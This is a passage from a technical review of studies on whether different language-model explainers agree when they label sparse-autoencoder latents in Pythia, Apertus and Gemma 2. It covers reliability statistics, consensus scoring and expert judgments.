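|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Pythia | 0.747 (0.591 to 0.854) | 0.178 | 0.824 |
| | Apertus | 0.846 (0.796 to 0.886) | 0.071 | 0.926 |
| Simulation | Pythia | 0.568 (0.362 to 0.728) | −0.021 | 0.860 |
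| | Apertus | 0.435 (0.250 to 0.615) | −0.049 | 0.930 |
| Purity | Pythia | 0.480 (0.318 to 0.627) | −0.010 | 0.650 |
| | Apertus | 0.289 (0.140 to 0.436) | −0.078 | 0.849 |
| Fuzzing | Pythia | 0.295 (−0.133 to 0.647) | 0.349 | 0.240 |
| | Apertus | 0.129 (−0.125 to 0.370) | 0.162 | 0.267 |

By the team's thresholds, the two explainers agree well on detection for Apertus, moderately on detection and simulation for Pythia, and poorly on everything else. Many of the intervals are wide; for simulation on Pythia, the interval runs from poor to nearly good agreement.

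**Detection.** The figure is high because, for most latents, the number of passages the scorer got right differed by at most one between the two explainers' labels. The scorer gave a yes or no for ten activating and ten random passages, so one changed answer moves the score by 0.05, and every detection score in the paper's examples is a multiple of 0.05. The reported spread of scores and the ICC together imply that the two explainers' scores for a latent typically differed by 0.03 to 0.04, which is less than one answer.

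The scores do agree, but the test cannot distinguish similar labels because all the negative passages were random. A narrow label and a broad one can both do well against random text, as with the two labels about months. The scores were also oddly low. Latent 2208 of Pythia, labelled "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", scored only 0.650, although algebra should be easy to pick out among random passages. The cause may be the printed detection prompt, which gives the fuzzing instruction to return 1 if a sentence "is correctly labeled" and 0 if its tokens are mislabelled.

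Mean fuzzing scores were 0.55 on Pythia and 0.52 on Apertus for both explainers, against 0.5 for guessing. If the scorer is close to guessing, its scores can't agree across labels, whoever wrote them, and they didn't agree well even between paraphrases of one label. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing should not be used alone as a measure, which is right for their version of the test. A better implementation might give steadier results, since Paulo and colleagues got a median of 0.76 with Llama 70B as both explainer and scorer. The low ICC here is therefore weak evidence that the explainers disagreed.

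On Pythia, changing the explainer moved a latent's simulation score about as much as a paraphrase did, although the ICC is 0.568 between explainers and 0.860 between paraphrases. The ICC between explainers is lower mostly because the latents in that experiment had more similar scores. The standard deviation of simulation scores across latents was about 0.18 in the explainer experiment and 0.31 in the paraphrase experiment. The variance within a latent, which is the total variance multiplied by one minus the ICC, is 0.014 in both.

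On Apertus the same calculation gives 0.026 for explainers and 0.014 for paraphrases, so the explainer mattered more than the wording there. A within-latent variance of 0.014 also means that two labels for one latent typically differ by 0.17 in simulation score, while the explainers' means on Pythia (0.740 for Gemini Flash and 0.753 for GPT-4o-mini) differ by only 0.013. Explainers with similar means can therefore still differ widely on single latents, which could not be seen from the medians in the earlier comparisons.

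### Latent 2208 and the draws

The lowest ICC values come from the draws. The paper's main example of this is latent 2208, discussed earlier, which has a stable label but unstable simulation scores. Van der Ben and colleagues attribute the noise to the test passages.

The averages over all latents suggest something more specific.

| Mean simulation score | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
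|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.206 | 0.273 | 0.522 | 0.081 | −0.124 |
| Apertus | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.459 | 0.085 | −0.128 |
| Latent 2208 (Pythia) | 0.251 | 0.729 | 0.498 | −0.008 | −0.177 |

The mean scores differ by up to 0.65 between draws, and they rise and fall together on two unrelated models. If each latent had received its own random passages, the random variation would have averaged out over 239 latents, leaving the means within about 0.04 of one another. Something common to all the latents in a draw must therefore have moved the scores. The paper doesn't explain this. One possibility is a reused random seed, which would pick passages of the same rank, in the same order, for every latent. If the scorer's guesses depend on a passage's place in the list, the scores of all the latents would then rise or fall together in each draw.

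Latent 2208 mostly follows this shared pattern, scoring within 0.09 of the mean for all Pythia latents in every draw except draw 1. Its swing from −0.177 to 0.729 therefore reflects the five draws more than anything about this latent or algebra. This strengthens the point that a steady label can get unsteady scores. An analyst who ran the test only once, with draw 4, would have found that labels on average predict slightly worse than nothing.

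The shared shifts also help to explain the negative values in the table, which are strange for a share of variance. The formula estimates the share from a sample, and the estimate can fall below zero when scores vary more within latents than between them. *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain*, a study of brain scans, treats such values as zero. Van der Ben and colleagues take them to mean that the rankings are less consistent than chance. This goes too far, because the version of the ICC they use for draws counts a shift common to all latents as noise within each. Removing the shift, using the reported means and standard deviations, leaves an ICC of roughly 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, both still very poor.

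The simulation test may add to the problem. The paper describes it as a prediction for each token, but the printed prompt calls for one number per text from the scorer. A correlation over a small set of passages is much noisier than one over hundreds of tokens. This paper's simulation scores and those from Paulo and colleagues probably don't measure the same thing.

### The scorer that graded its own labels

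Gemini Flash scored both sets of labels, but the means show no sign that it favoured its own. On Pythia, Gemini Flash's labels did slightly better on detection (0.643 against 0.637), fuzzing and purity, while GPT-4o-mini's did better on simulation. On Apertus, GPT-4o-mini's labels had the higher mean on all four scores, with the widest gap on simulation (0.709 against 0.672).

A bias could still affect individual latents without changing the means. Gemini Flash may misread the same kinds of passage when scoring as when explaining, and so give its own wrong labels good scores. Only a second scorer could show this, and the team lists its use of a single scorer as a limitation. They raise the same concern about the paraphrases, which Gemini Flash also wrote, and tested it by having GPT-4o-mini write them instead. The ICC on Pythia was then 0.797 for simulation and 0.868 for detection, both close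 to the original figures, but purity fell from 0.650 to 0.459.

*C²R* rescored all its labels with GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini and found correlations above 0.81 between the two sets of scores for every method it compared. This suggests that the two scorers order the labels similarly, but both come from the same developer, and a correlation ignores any uniform difference between them. It is unknown whether Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini would have ranked these labels alike.

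The study also does not cover strong explainers. Van der Ben and colleagues place both of their explainers below the top tier of their model families, and both are now old. A more capable pair might agree more often because both would find the right pattern, or they might write more detailed labels that differ in more places.

### The explainer's share of the variance

The paper's main claim is that choices in the procedure account for more of the variance in scores than the type of dictionary does. To support it, the team fitted a model that splits the variance among the corpus, the draw, the explainer, the paraphrase and the architecture.

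| Share of variance (%) | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pythia, detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Pythia, purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Apertus, simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Apertus, detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Apertus, fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
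| Apertus, purity | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

These figures are from the paper's appendix. Some differ from those in the main text, which lists the draw's share of simulation on Pythia as 59% instead of 50%. The appendix is the better source because it lists every share with a confidence interval.

The explainer's share is only 5 to 11% throughout, but the total excludes stable differences between latents, since each row adds up to about 100 without them. The 5% for simulation is a share of the variance that the procedure and the architecture introduce. It is therefore compatible with an ICC of 0.568, which puts 43% of the variance in the explainer experiment within latents. The share also depends on what the team varied. They compared similar explainers and very dissimilar corpora, from encyclopedia articles to source code. The proportions could be quite different with a strong and a weak explainer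 and two collections of web text.

The comparison with architecture has another weakness. Latents from different dictionaries have no one-to-one match, so the team could compare only the average scores of whole dictionaries, whereas it could follow each latent across draws and explainers. Averages over 250 latents are bound to be steadier than individual scores. On the averages alone, the explainer matters less than the dictionary. Changing the explainer moved the mean simulation score by 0.013 on Pythia and 0.037 on Apertus, while changing the architecture moved it by up to 0.154 and 0.167. Changing the draw moved it by 0.65 and 0.59, so for simulation the draws do justify the paper's warning about comparing dictionaries.

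The team measured the differences between architectures with Cohen's d, the gap between two means in units of their standard deviation, and reported that they were all small on Apertus. The means and deviations in the appendix give a d of about 0.7 for detection between two of the Apertus dictionaries, which is closer to medium than to small on the paper's own scale. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* does support the general worry. It examined SAEBench, the standard set of tests for these dictionaries, and found that repeating a test on the same dictionary with a new random seed changes the result more than researchers had assumed.

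### Whether an analyst would pick the same latents

Agreement in selection is where the choice of explainer shows most clearly. Van der Ben and colleagues rank the latents by score under each explainer and compare the top ten. The Jaccard index of two lists is the number of latents on both, divided by the number on at least one. For two lists of length k drawn at random from N latents, the paper puts the expected index at

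k / (2N − k)

and the lift is the observed index divided by this one. A lift of 1 means no more overlap than chance.

The largest lift between explainers, 20.83, is for purity on Pythia. The reported values fit a pool of 248 latents, for which the chance index is 10 / 486 = 0.0206. The observed index was therefore 20.83 × 0.0206 = 0.429, or 6/14. The two lists share six of the fourteen latents that appear on at least one of them. Even with this lift, an analyst who changed explainers would replace four of her ten latents.

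The same conversion works for the other scores. The Apertus values are consistent with a pool of 177 latents, although the team compared labels for 256.

| Latents in common | Pythia, top 10 | Pythia, top 20 | Apertus, top 10 | Apertus, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by simulation | 4 | 11 | 3 | 7 |
| Ranked by detection | 1 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Ranked by fuzzing | 3 | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| Ranked by purity | 6 | 13 | 2 | 7 |
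| Expected by chance | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

In most cases the two explainers share fewer than half of the top ten. Each count is rough because it comes from a single pair of lists. For simulation on Pythia, the interval for the lift runs from 0.88, which is about chance, to 20.83.

Detection on Pythia has one of the highest ICCs in the study, yet the two explainers' top-ten lists share only one latent. This is probably because the scores are coarse. They move in steps of 0.05, and most latents are within a step or two of 0.64, so many tie near the top and a single changed answer decides which of them make the list. Keeping every latent above a fixed score might produce more agreement than taking the ten best, but the team did not test cutoffs.

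Paraphrasing the labels gives a useful upper bound on the agreement to expect between explainers. On Pythia, about nine of the top ten latents by detection score stayed in the top ten after the labels were reworded, as did about seven of the top ten by simulation score. When the test passages were redrawn instead, the two top-ten lists by simulation score overlapped no more than random lists would. An analyst ranking latents by simulation score therefore has more reason to worry about her test passages than about her explainer.

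These results all concern selecting latents by score. The study did not measure selection by searching the labels for a topic, but the low similarity between the explainers' labels suggests that a search for "law" or "deception" could well return different latents depending on which explainer wrote the labels.

The four unrelated labels for latent 63699 had simulation scores of 0.677, 0.773, 0.823 and 0.822. Each label was scored on passages from its own corpus, so the scores are not directly comparable. But an analyst who saw only the scores would think the latent was stable and its description reliable.

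### The proposed check

Van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers run a stability check before they interpret scores. The researcher repeats the whole evaluation several times, changing only one factor, by default the random draw of passages. She then computes the ICC across the repetitions and the Jaccard lift between their top lists. An ICC below 0.5 or a lift below 2 counts as a failure. The team's five draws on Pythia took about 6,000 calls to a language model and six hours, so the check is practical for a few hundred latents.

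Three of the eight results in the team's comparison of explainers meet the ICC threshold (detection on both models and simulation on Pythia). All eight meet the lift threshold, including detection on Pythia, where the two lists share one latent. With a pool of 248 latents, a lift of 2 corresponds to an average of 0.8 shared latents out of ten, so the threshold only rules out lists that are practically unrelated. Reporting the number of shared latents would be clearer.

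They also propose a checklist of what a paper should report:

- the corpus, with its size and domain
- how many activating examples the explainer saw and how the researchers chose them
- the number of independent draws
- the explainer's name and version
- at least one measure of stability

The list omits the scorer, the prompts and the floor for label similarities. Paulo and colleagues had already found that different scorers give the same labels different scores, and this study's detection prompt shows how much one line of instructions might affect the results. The floor takes almost no compute once the embeddings exist.

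## Three explainers and three experts on one layer of Gemma 2 9B

Van der Ben and colleagues compared two explainers, and no person judged the labels. *DECODE* (Dohyun Kim, Jaeung Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses three explainers, scores how far they agree on each latent, and includes the verdicts of three interpretability researchers. The paper presents an interface for finding bad labels in a large dictionary, so its figures on agreement are a by-product and it omits some details that matter here. The figures cover agreement in meaning among the explainers and agreement among people about which labels are good enough to keep, which is a form of agreement in selection.

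### Three labels from three prompts

The latents come from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, three quarters of the way through the model. They belong to a dictionary of 16,384 latents in *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection released by Google DeepMind. According to Neuronpedia's *GEMMA-2-9B · 31-GEMMASCOPE-RES-16K*, about 118 of the 16,384 (0.7%) are active on a typical token.

Kim and colleagues ran one explainer themselves and took the labels of the other two from Neuronpedia. They state that the explainers' inputs differed. The table combines their description with Neuronpedia's notes on its prompts *oai_token-act-pair* and *np_acts-logits-general*.

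| Explainer | Who ran it | What it saw for each latent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Kim and colleagues | 20 activating examples, five from each quarter of the activation range |
| GPT-4o mini | Neuronpedia | tokens paired with their activations, in OpenAI's prompt for neurons |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Neuronpedia | 24 tokens around each strongest activation, plus the ten tokens that the latent makes most likely to come next |

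The last two rows are inferred from Neuronpedia's page for a latent in layer 24 of the same model, which lists GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with these prompts. Kim and colleagues probably used labels of the same types.

Explainer and input are therefore confounded. If Llama and Gemini label a latent differently, the cause may be the model or the input. A change of input alone can change a label, as it did for Paulo and colleagues' buffer latent when the explainer was given examples from the whole activation range instead of only the strongest ones. So DECODE's data cannot show how much Llama, GPT-4o mini and Gemini differ as explainers.

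The prompts also produce labels of different lengths. Neuronpedia's notes on the Gemini prompt list 20 recent labels for another model, Gemma 3 27B. Most are a few words long, such as "legal representation" and "browser developer tools", but one runs to several hundred words because the explainer output its reasoning and never reached an answer. GPT-4o mini usually writes a full phrase.

Different explainers give similar labels to some latents. For latent 16361 in layer 31 of instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia shows a GPT-4o mini label that mentions "surnames and their variations" and a Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite label that reads "surname definitions". The three labels it shows for latent 16141 in the same dictionary are hard to reconcile. GPT-4o mini describes texts that present evidence or results, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite writes "presenting many details", and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash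 lists words that come next, such as "of" and "showed". The two Gemini models had the same type of prompt, so the input can't explain the difference between their labels.

Neuronpedia users can also request extra labels. For a few latents in DECODE's own dictionary, they requested labels from other explainers with the same prompt type as GPT-4o mini. The pages for these latents come closer to a comparison of explainers alone. The labels below are abridged.

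| Latent | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Tokens the latent makes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5305 | hardware and signal processing | electronic circuits and hardware | "logic", "pull", "pin" |
| 5506 | legal terminology and definitions | definitions of specialised terms | opening quotation marks |
| 14773 | medical or technical processes | numerical values and measurements | "lasted", "briefly", words for "during" |
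| 5546 | inquiry and information gathering | numerical values and measurements | "And" and its equivalents in Chinese, Korean and Thai |

The labels for latent 5305 match, and a third explainer on Neuronpedia, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also describes circuit components. All four Neuronpedia labels for latent 5506 are about definitions, but only GPT-4o mini's is limited to legal definitions. An analyst searching the catalogue for legal latents would find this one only under that label.

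Latent 14773 has four different labels on Neuronpedia. Besides the two in the table, Claude 3.5 Haiku's label describes the language of research methods, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's describes things exposed to heat or temperature changes. The tokens in the last column suggest that the four labels are connected by duration. The latent promotes "lasted", "lasting" and the words for "during" in Dutch, Indonesian and Ukrainian, so it is probably active where a text is about to state how long something went on, as laboratory protocols and heat treatments often do. Only Claude Haiku 4.5's label mentions durations, as one of several kinds of number.

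The two explanations of latent 5546 on Neuronpedia's page, by GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, have nothing in common, and neither mentions that the latent promotes "and". This latent is active on 5.6% of tokens, almost eight times the dictionary's average, and each model may have described whatever topic the passages happened to share. Gemini's prompt in DECODE would have included the promoted tokens. For latents like these two, Gemini had information that Llama and GPT-4o mini lacked, so a disagreement would be weak evidence about which model reads text better.

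Someone had a reason to look at each of these latents, so four pages don't show how common each outcome is. The pages also list no Gemini labels, so readers can't see DECODE's three labels side by side there.

### The consensus score

Kim and colleagues needed one number per latent for how far the three labels agree. Their method works on phrases instead of whole labels.

1. Software splits each label into phrases at its clause boundaries.
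2. An embedding model turns every phrase into a vector.
3. A clustering algorithm groups the phrases whose vectors are similar, whichever explainer they came from.
4. Each phrase gets a weight of one divided by the number of phrases in its label, so a long label counts no more than a short one.

With three explainers, the score then follows from two formulas:

cluster score = (explainers in the cluster − 1) / 2 × (sum of the weights of its phrases)

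consensus = (sum of all cluster scores) / 3

A cluster's first factor is 0 if its phrases come from only one explainer, ½ if they come from two, and 1 if they come from all three, so a cluster from a single explainer scores zero. The consensus score is 1 only if every phrase belongs to a cluster that has phrases from all three explainers.

In an invented example, a latent is active on the names of months in court judgments, and three explainers describe it as follows.

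| Explainer | Phrase | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | names of months | 0.5 |
| A | court hearings | 0.5 |
| B | months of the year | 1 |
| C | month names | 0.5 |
| C | formal legal documents | 0.5 |

The three phrases about months form one cluster. Its weights add up to 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2 and it includes all three explainers, so its score is 2. If the algorithm puts "court hearings" and "formal legal documents" in separate clusters, each scores zero, and the consensus is 2/3 = 0.67. If it puts them together, the second cluster has a total weight of 1 and includes two explainers, so it scores 0.5, and the consensus rises to 2.5/3 = 0.83.

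Whether court hearings and legal documents count as the same idea depends on the similarity threshold at which the algorithm stops merging. Kim and colleagues write that they chose this threshold to maximise the mean "inter-cluster" similarity, and give the details in their supplement. Taken literally, this would make the clusters as alike as possible, which is the opposite of what clustering is for. They may have meant similarity within clusters, but that is highest when every phrase is in its own cluster. If the embedding model gives even unrelated phrases high similarity scores, as E5 does, a small change in the threshold also moves many phrases in or out of a cluster.

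How the software splits labels can also change the score. GPT-4o mini's full label for the surname latent is "references to names and their meanings, particularly focusing on surnames and their variations". Gemini 2.0 Flash's label is "surnames and their origins", and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's is "surname definitions". If the software treats GPT-4o mini's label as one phrase and clusters it with the other two, the consensus is 1. If it splits the label at the comma and the part about names stays outside the cluster, the consensus is 0.83.

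Different situations can earn the same score. If A and B write the same single phrase and C writes something unrelated, the cluster of A and B has a total weight of 2 and a factor of ½, so the consensus is 1/3. If each explainer instead writes three phrases, one of which is common to all, the shared cluster has a total weight of 3 × 1/3 = 1 and a factor of 1, so the consensus is again 1/3. An analyst would want to treat these cases differently, because the first has a majority and a dissenter, while the second has three labels that overlap a little.

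Omitting details can also raise the score. In the month example, B's label omits the court setting, and its one phrase carries full weight. If B had added a correct detail that no other explainer mentioned, such as the day number that follows the month, each of B's phrases would have weighed 0.5 and the consensus would have dropped from 0.67 to 0.50. If all three explainers had written only "names of months", the consensus would have been 1, the maximum.

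Kim and colleagues compute the score for every latent, but their article gives neither its average nor its distribution. It therefore omits the figure most relevant to explainer agreement, the share of the 16,384 real latents on which the three explainers converge. They use the score only in the interface, which shows the clusters to users and feeds measures of consensus to its classifiers.

### Three researchers, five categories

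The human part of the study consists of three sessions of three hours each. Participant P1 had a master's degree and a year and a half of interpretability research, P2 was a PhD student with three years in interpretability and alignment, and P3 was a PhD student with one year. After a half-hour tutorial, each worked alone for about two hours on sorting all 16,384 latents into five categories.

No one can inspect 16,384 latents in two hours, so the expert judged some of them, and a classifier trained on those answers judged the rest. The interface chose which latents to show the expert, first typical ones and later those whose classification was uncertain. Kim and colleagues call the expert's answers manual labels and the classifier's answers propagated labels. This report calls both kinds verdicts, because they are judgments about a latent, such as "well explained", and could be confused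 with the explainers' labels.

The work had three stages. In the first, the expert compared pairs of latents with similar directions and looked for arbitrary splits. P1 found that latent 13143 was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", while latent 13256 was active on "state". Each label looked right on its own, but P1 judged the split arbitrary because the first latent covered every such word except "state". In the second stage, the expert read activating examples and decided whether the three labels described them. In the third, the expert identified what was wrong with the labels that failed.

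The next table gives the number of latents each expert judged by hand and the total after the classifier filled in the rest.

| Category | Meaning | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-Explained | the labels fit the passages | 41 / 8,403 | 40 / 7,567 | 61 / 7,319 |
| Noisy Activation | the passages share no pattern | 16 / 7,123 | 20 / 7,369 | 25 / 7,613 |
| Missed Syntax | the labels omit a surface pattern, such as a shared word part | 3 / 70 | 6 / 1,187 | 4 / 820 |
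| Missed Context | the labels omit a shared topic, domain or tone | 2 / 731 | 3 / 243 | 2 / 590 |
| Incoherent Splitting | two latents divide one concept arbitrarily | 26 / 57 | 16 / 18 | 14 / 42 |
| All | | 88 / 16,384 | 85 / 16,384 | 106 / 16,384 |

The experts look close on the two big categories, calling 45 to 51% of the dictionary well explained and 43 to 46% noisy. They are far apart on the two categories for explainer mistakes, where P2's total for Missed Syntax is 17 times P1's. Those totals rest on very few judgments. P1's classifier learned the Missed Context category from two latents and then assigned 729 more to it. All three experts called this last stage the hardest, and P3 said surface patterns were easier to overlook than semantic ones.

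The experts may have disagreed about individual latents even though their totals were similar. The article doesn't give the overlap between P1's 8,403 well-explained latents and P3's 7,319, which could be almost complete or less than half. An analyst who works only with well-explained latents would need to know that overlap.

Kim and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected agreement between two raters, of 0.481 to 0.663 across the three pairs of experts. They call this moderate to substantial, and say that the experts differed mainly in how strictly they separated Well-Explained from Noisy Activation. They don't say which verdicts they used to calculate kappa, but they report it in a passage about latents that several experts had judged by hand, so they most likely used the verdicts on those latents.

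If so, the samples are very small. The experts judged 233 different latents by hand, of which 200 had one judge, 20 had two and 13 had all three. The paper reports how many different latents each pair covered, which gives the overlap by subtraction. P1 and P2 covered 157, so they shared 88 + 85 − 157 = 16. P1 and P3 shared 25, and P2 and P3 shared 18.

With so few latents, and with the experts' overall mix of categories, the 95% interval around each kappa extends about 0.25 to 0.35 in either direction. The lowest value, 0.481, is therefore compatible with anything from poor to very good agreement, and the difference between the lowest and highest pairs is too small to interpret. The experts gave the same verdict on roughly two thirds to three quarters of the latents they shared. The interface steered them towards uncertain cases, which should lower agreement, while the shared tutorial and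 display of consensus clusters should raise it.

If kappa instead covers all 16,384 latents, it mostly measures how alike three classifiers are. All three were the same type and used the same measurements of each latent.

### Verdicts by hand and by classifier

To check the experts' verdicts, Kim and colleagues built a reference set from the 233 hand-judged latents. Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the paper's writers independently assigned each latent a category, using the same evidence the experts had seen in the interface. The writer then read Claude's rationale for each choice and settled on a final category, without seeing the experts' verdicts. The work took about eight hours, or two minutes per latent, while the experts had spent between half a minute and just over a minute on each judgment.

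Two minutes allowed the human judge more care than the experts could take, but the result is still one person's reading of categories that the judge's own team invented. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and call the set a standard for comparison instead of ground truth. An expert who understood "noisy" a little differently after a half-hour tutorial would lose points without having misread any latent. The article also doesn't report how often the human judge and Claude agreed before the judge read the rationales. That would have been a useful measure of agreement in its own right, since a fluent argument for one answer is likely to sway someone who has just read it.

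The paper scores verdicts by macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones. The reference set has 16 Missed Syntax latents and 11 Missed Context latents, so getting one more Missed Context latent right can move the macro-F1 by a point or two.

| Who gave the verdicts | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Scores only, no human | 0.36 |
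| One expert with classifier | 0.40, 0.37, 0.41 |
| Two experts with classifiers | 0.53, 0.54, 0.50 |
| All three experts | 0.62 |
| One expert, hand verdicts only | 0.60, 0.65, 0.63 |
| One expert, classifier verdicts only | 0.29, 0.23, 0.25 |

The last two rows show that each expert reached 0.60 to 0.65 by hand and that the classifiers lowered the combined figures. This is why single experts appear to barely beat a rule that uses the interpretability scores without any human judgment, while three experts together appear to do much better.

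More experts helped in Kim and colleagues' study because they looked at more latents. Kim and colleagues conclude that researchers should aggregate the judgments of several experts, but the study has little evidence that three opinions on the same latent beat one. The reference set contains only latents that somebody had judged by hand, so when all three experts pool their work, a hand verdict replaces every classifier verdict. That is why the group's 0.62 is about the same as one expert's hand verdicts. In the paper's breakdown, replacing classifier verdicts with hand verdicts gained 158 correct answers, summed over the three sessions, and majority voting gained 9.

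The breakdown also shows that the classifiers imitate people poorly. In 420 cases in the reference set, one expert's classifier had supplied a verdict on a latent that another expert had judged by hand. Pooling changed 259 of these verdicts, so classifier and human seem to have differed about six times in ten. The reference set leans towards difficult latents, and the classifiers presumably do better on easy ones, though nobody has measured how much better.

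This matters for the paper's main finding, that most failures come from the dictionary and few from the explainers. For all three experts, noisy latents were the main failure, at 43 to 46% of the dictionary, but only 18 to 24% of the latents they judged by hand were noisy. The hand-judged latents weren't a random sample, so neither figure is a reliable estimate, but the larger one comes mostly from the classifiers.

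An automatic cutoff may also have pushed the three totals together. In the second stage, the interface failed every latent whose average interpretability score was below a cutoff, which the team set to 0.35 by default so that passes and failures were roughly balanced. If the experts kept the default, about half of the dictionary had failed before any of them looked at it, which would help explain why all three called about half of it well explained. The value is odd because, according to the paper, guessing gives 0.5 on each of the scores. Either the average is on a different scale or about half of the dictionary scores worse than guessing.

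The rule that used only scores called 58% of the noisy latents well explained and recognised 10% of them as noisy, while the experts recognised 67 to 87%. The rule found 84% of the well-explained latents, and the experts found 55 to 75%. Even with the reservations above, a latent can evidently have high scores and still lack any pattern a person can see, at least according to the reference judge. P1 ignored the scores, P3 said they had little influence, and P2 consulted them but never changed a verdict because of them.

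Some of the noisy latents may have a pattern that the interface didn't display. The experts saw activating passages, consensus clusters and scores, but not the tokens that a latent makes more likely. Latent 5546, which promotes "and" in several languages, could easily look noisy to someone who reads only the passages. Kim and colleagues accept that latents of this kind may deserve their own category. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *automating interpretability with agents 2*, list misidentifying such output latents as one of four ways automatic labels fail, along with sensitivity problems, factual errors and labels that are hard for people to read. They put the overall failure rate for labels from Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling software, at 38%, while DECODE's totals imply 49 to 55%. The two counts use different definitions of failure, so the gap isn't evidence that either is wrong.

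### Consensus as a stand-in for correctness

No one knows the true description of a latent, so Kim and colleagues use consensus among explainers as a substitute. They take the idea from qualitative research, where several people independently sort interview passages into themes. If the coders agree, their themes probably reflect something in the interviews rather than one coder's own associations. Similarly, a phrase that appears in the labels from Llama, GPT-4o mini and Gemini is less likely to be one model's invention.

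This is a sensible argument against idiosyncratic errors. If an explainer outputs its reasoning instead of a label, or bases its label on one odd passage out of 20, the result won't cluster with the others. The different inputs undermine the comparison between explainers, but they help here. If Gemini is given short windows and promoted tokens, Llama is given examples from the whole activation range, and both write about surnames, a quirk in one selection of passages can't be the reason they agree.

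The argument is much weaker against errors that explainers share, and language models do share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions and reports that they often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

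Choosing explainers from different companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that language models judging other models' answers were about as correlated when they came from different providers as when they came from the same one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got an item wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of items and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

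A simple model in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) helps show how this affects consensus. Each respondent is right with some probability. A respondent that is wrong makes either a shared mistake, which tempts all of them, or a mistake of its own. Suppose three explainers each find the right pattern for 70% of latents and make the shared mistake in 80% of the cases they get wrong.

If the explainers' errors are independent, all three are right on 0.7³ = 34.3% of latents and all three make the shared mistake on (0.3 × 0.8)³ = 1.4%, so a unanimous label is right 96% of the time. If all three explainers fail on the same latents, they are all right on 70% of latents and all make the shared mistake on 0.3 × 0.8³ = 15.4%, so a unanimous label is right only 82% of the time. *LLMs as a Jury* calls the probability of a unanimous wrong answer the shared-error floor, because no signal based on agreement can detect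 such answers.

All of this evidence comes from questions with definite answers, often with a handful of options. Free-text labels can be wrong in more ways, so explainers may make the same error less often than these studies suggest. Shared errors are also hard to measure. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on difficult science questions and found only 12 that both got wrong. The excess of identical wrong answers wasn't statistically significant, though the models were confident in them. On the other hand, excerpts that cut off the context, as in the earlier court judgments example, can lead every explainer to the same mistake.

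DECODE's Missed Syntax and Missed Context categories come close to a count of shared failures. They cover latents whose passages have a visible pattern that is absent from the combined phrases of all three explainers. In the reference set, 27 of 233 latents (12%) fall into these categories. A high consensus score would be misleading only for those where the explainers also agreed on what they wrote instead, and the article doesn't report how often that happened.

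Because consensus may reflect shared bias, Kim and colleagues added the interpretability scores as a second check. But Llama, one of the three explainers, also computes two of the three scores. Kim and colleagues argue that sorting passages leaves less room for favouritism than grading quality would, which is reasonable but doesn't fully resolve the problem. A label that all three explainers made too broad would also score well, because the non-activating passages are random.

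The experts' verdicts can't be used to validate consensus either, because they depend on it. The third-stage instructions describe low consensus as a sign that a latent is noisy, the classifiers use consensus measures as inputs, and the reference judge worked from the same display. If well-explained latents had higher consensus scores than noisy ones, the interface design would account for part of the difference, so a fair test would need judges who never see the clusters.

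The sessions also show how consensus labels can influence the person reading them. The interface displayed passages above the clusters, and P1 and P3 formed their own idea of a latent before reading the clusters. P1 couldn't interpret the passages for latent 582, so P1 took the cluster phrase "careful examination of records" as a hypothesis, checked it against the passages, found several that didn't fit and rejected the labels. P2 read the clusters first. For latent 10361, P2 searched the passages for the cluster's idea, "missing", found few matches and judged the latent not well explained. In the next stage, P2 noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and changed the verdict to well explained. The same thing happened with two other latents.

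Kim and colleagues attribute the three reversals to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and recommend that interfaces make users look at the evidence before the consensus. The advice seems right, but the three cases are ambiguous. For latent 10361, the consensus was apparently correct, and P2 at first took the word "missing" too literally. Alternatively, P2 may have had "missing" in mind and stretched "citation omitted" to fit. One person and three latents are too few to show which reading is right, but 10361, 15101 and 5026 all have public pages, so a second reader could judge them from the passages alone.

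## Human raters compared with each other and with machine judges

A study can measure agreement between people only if at least two of them look at the same latents. Most studies that recruit people do so for another reason, such as comparing two kinds of dictionary or checking a machine judge, and several have no such overlap. In EleutherAI's 2024 study, one person wrote all the human labels. DECODE used three experts, but they had so few latents in common that their kappa is not very informative.

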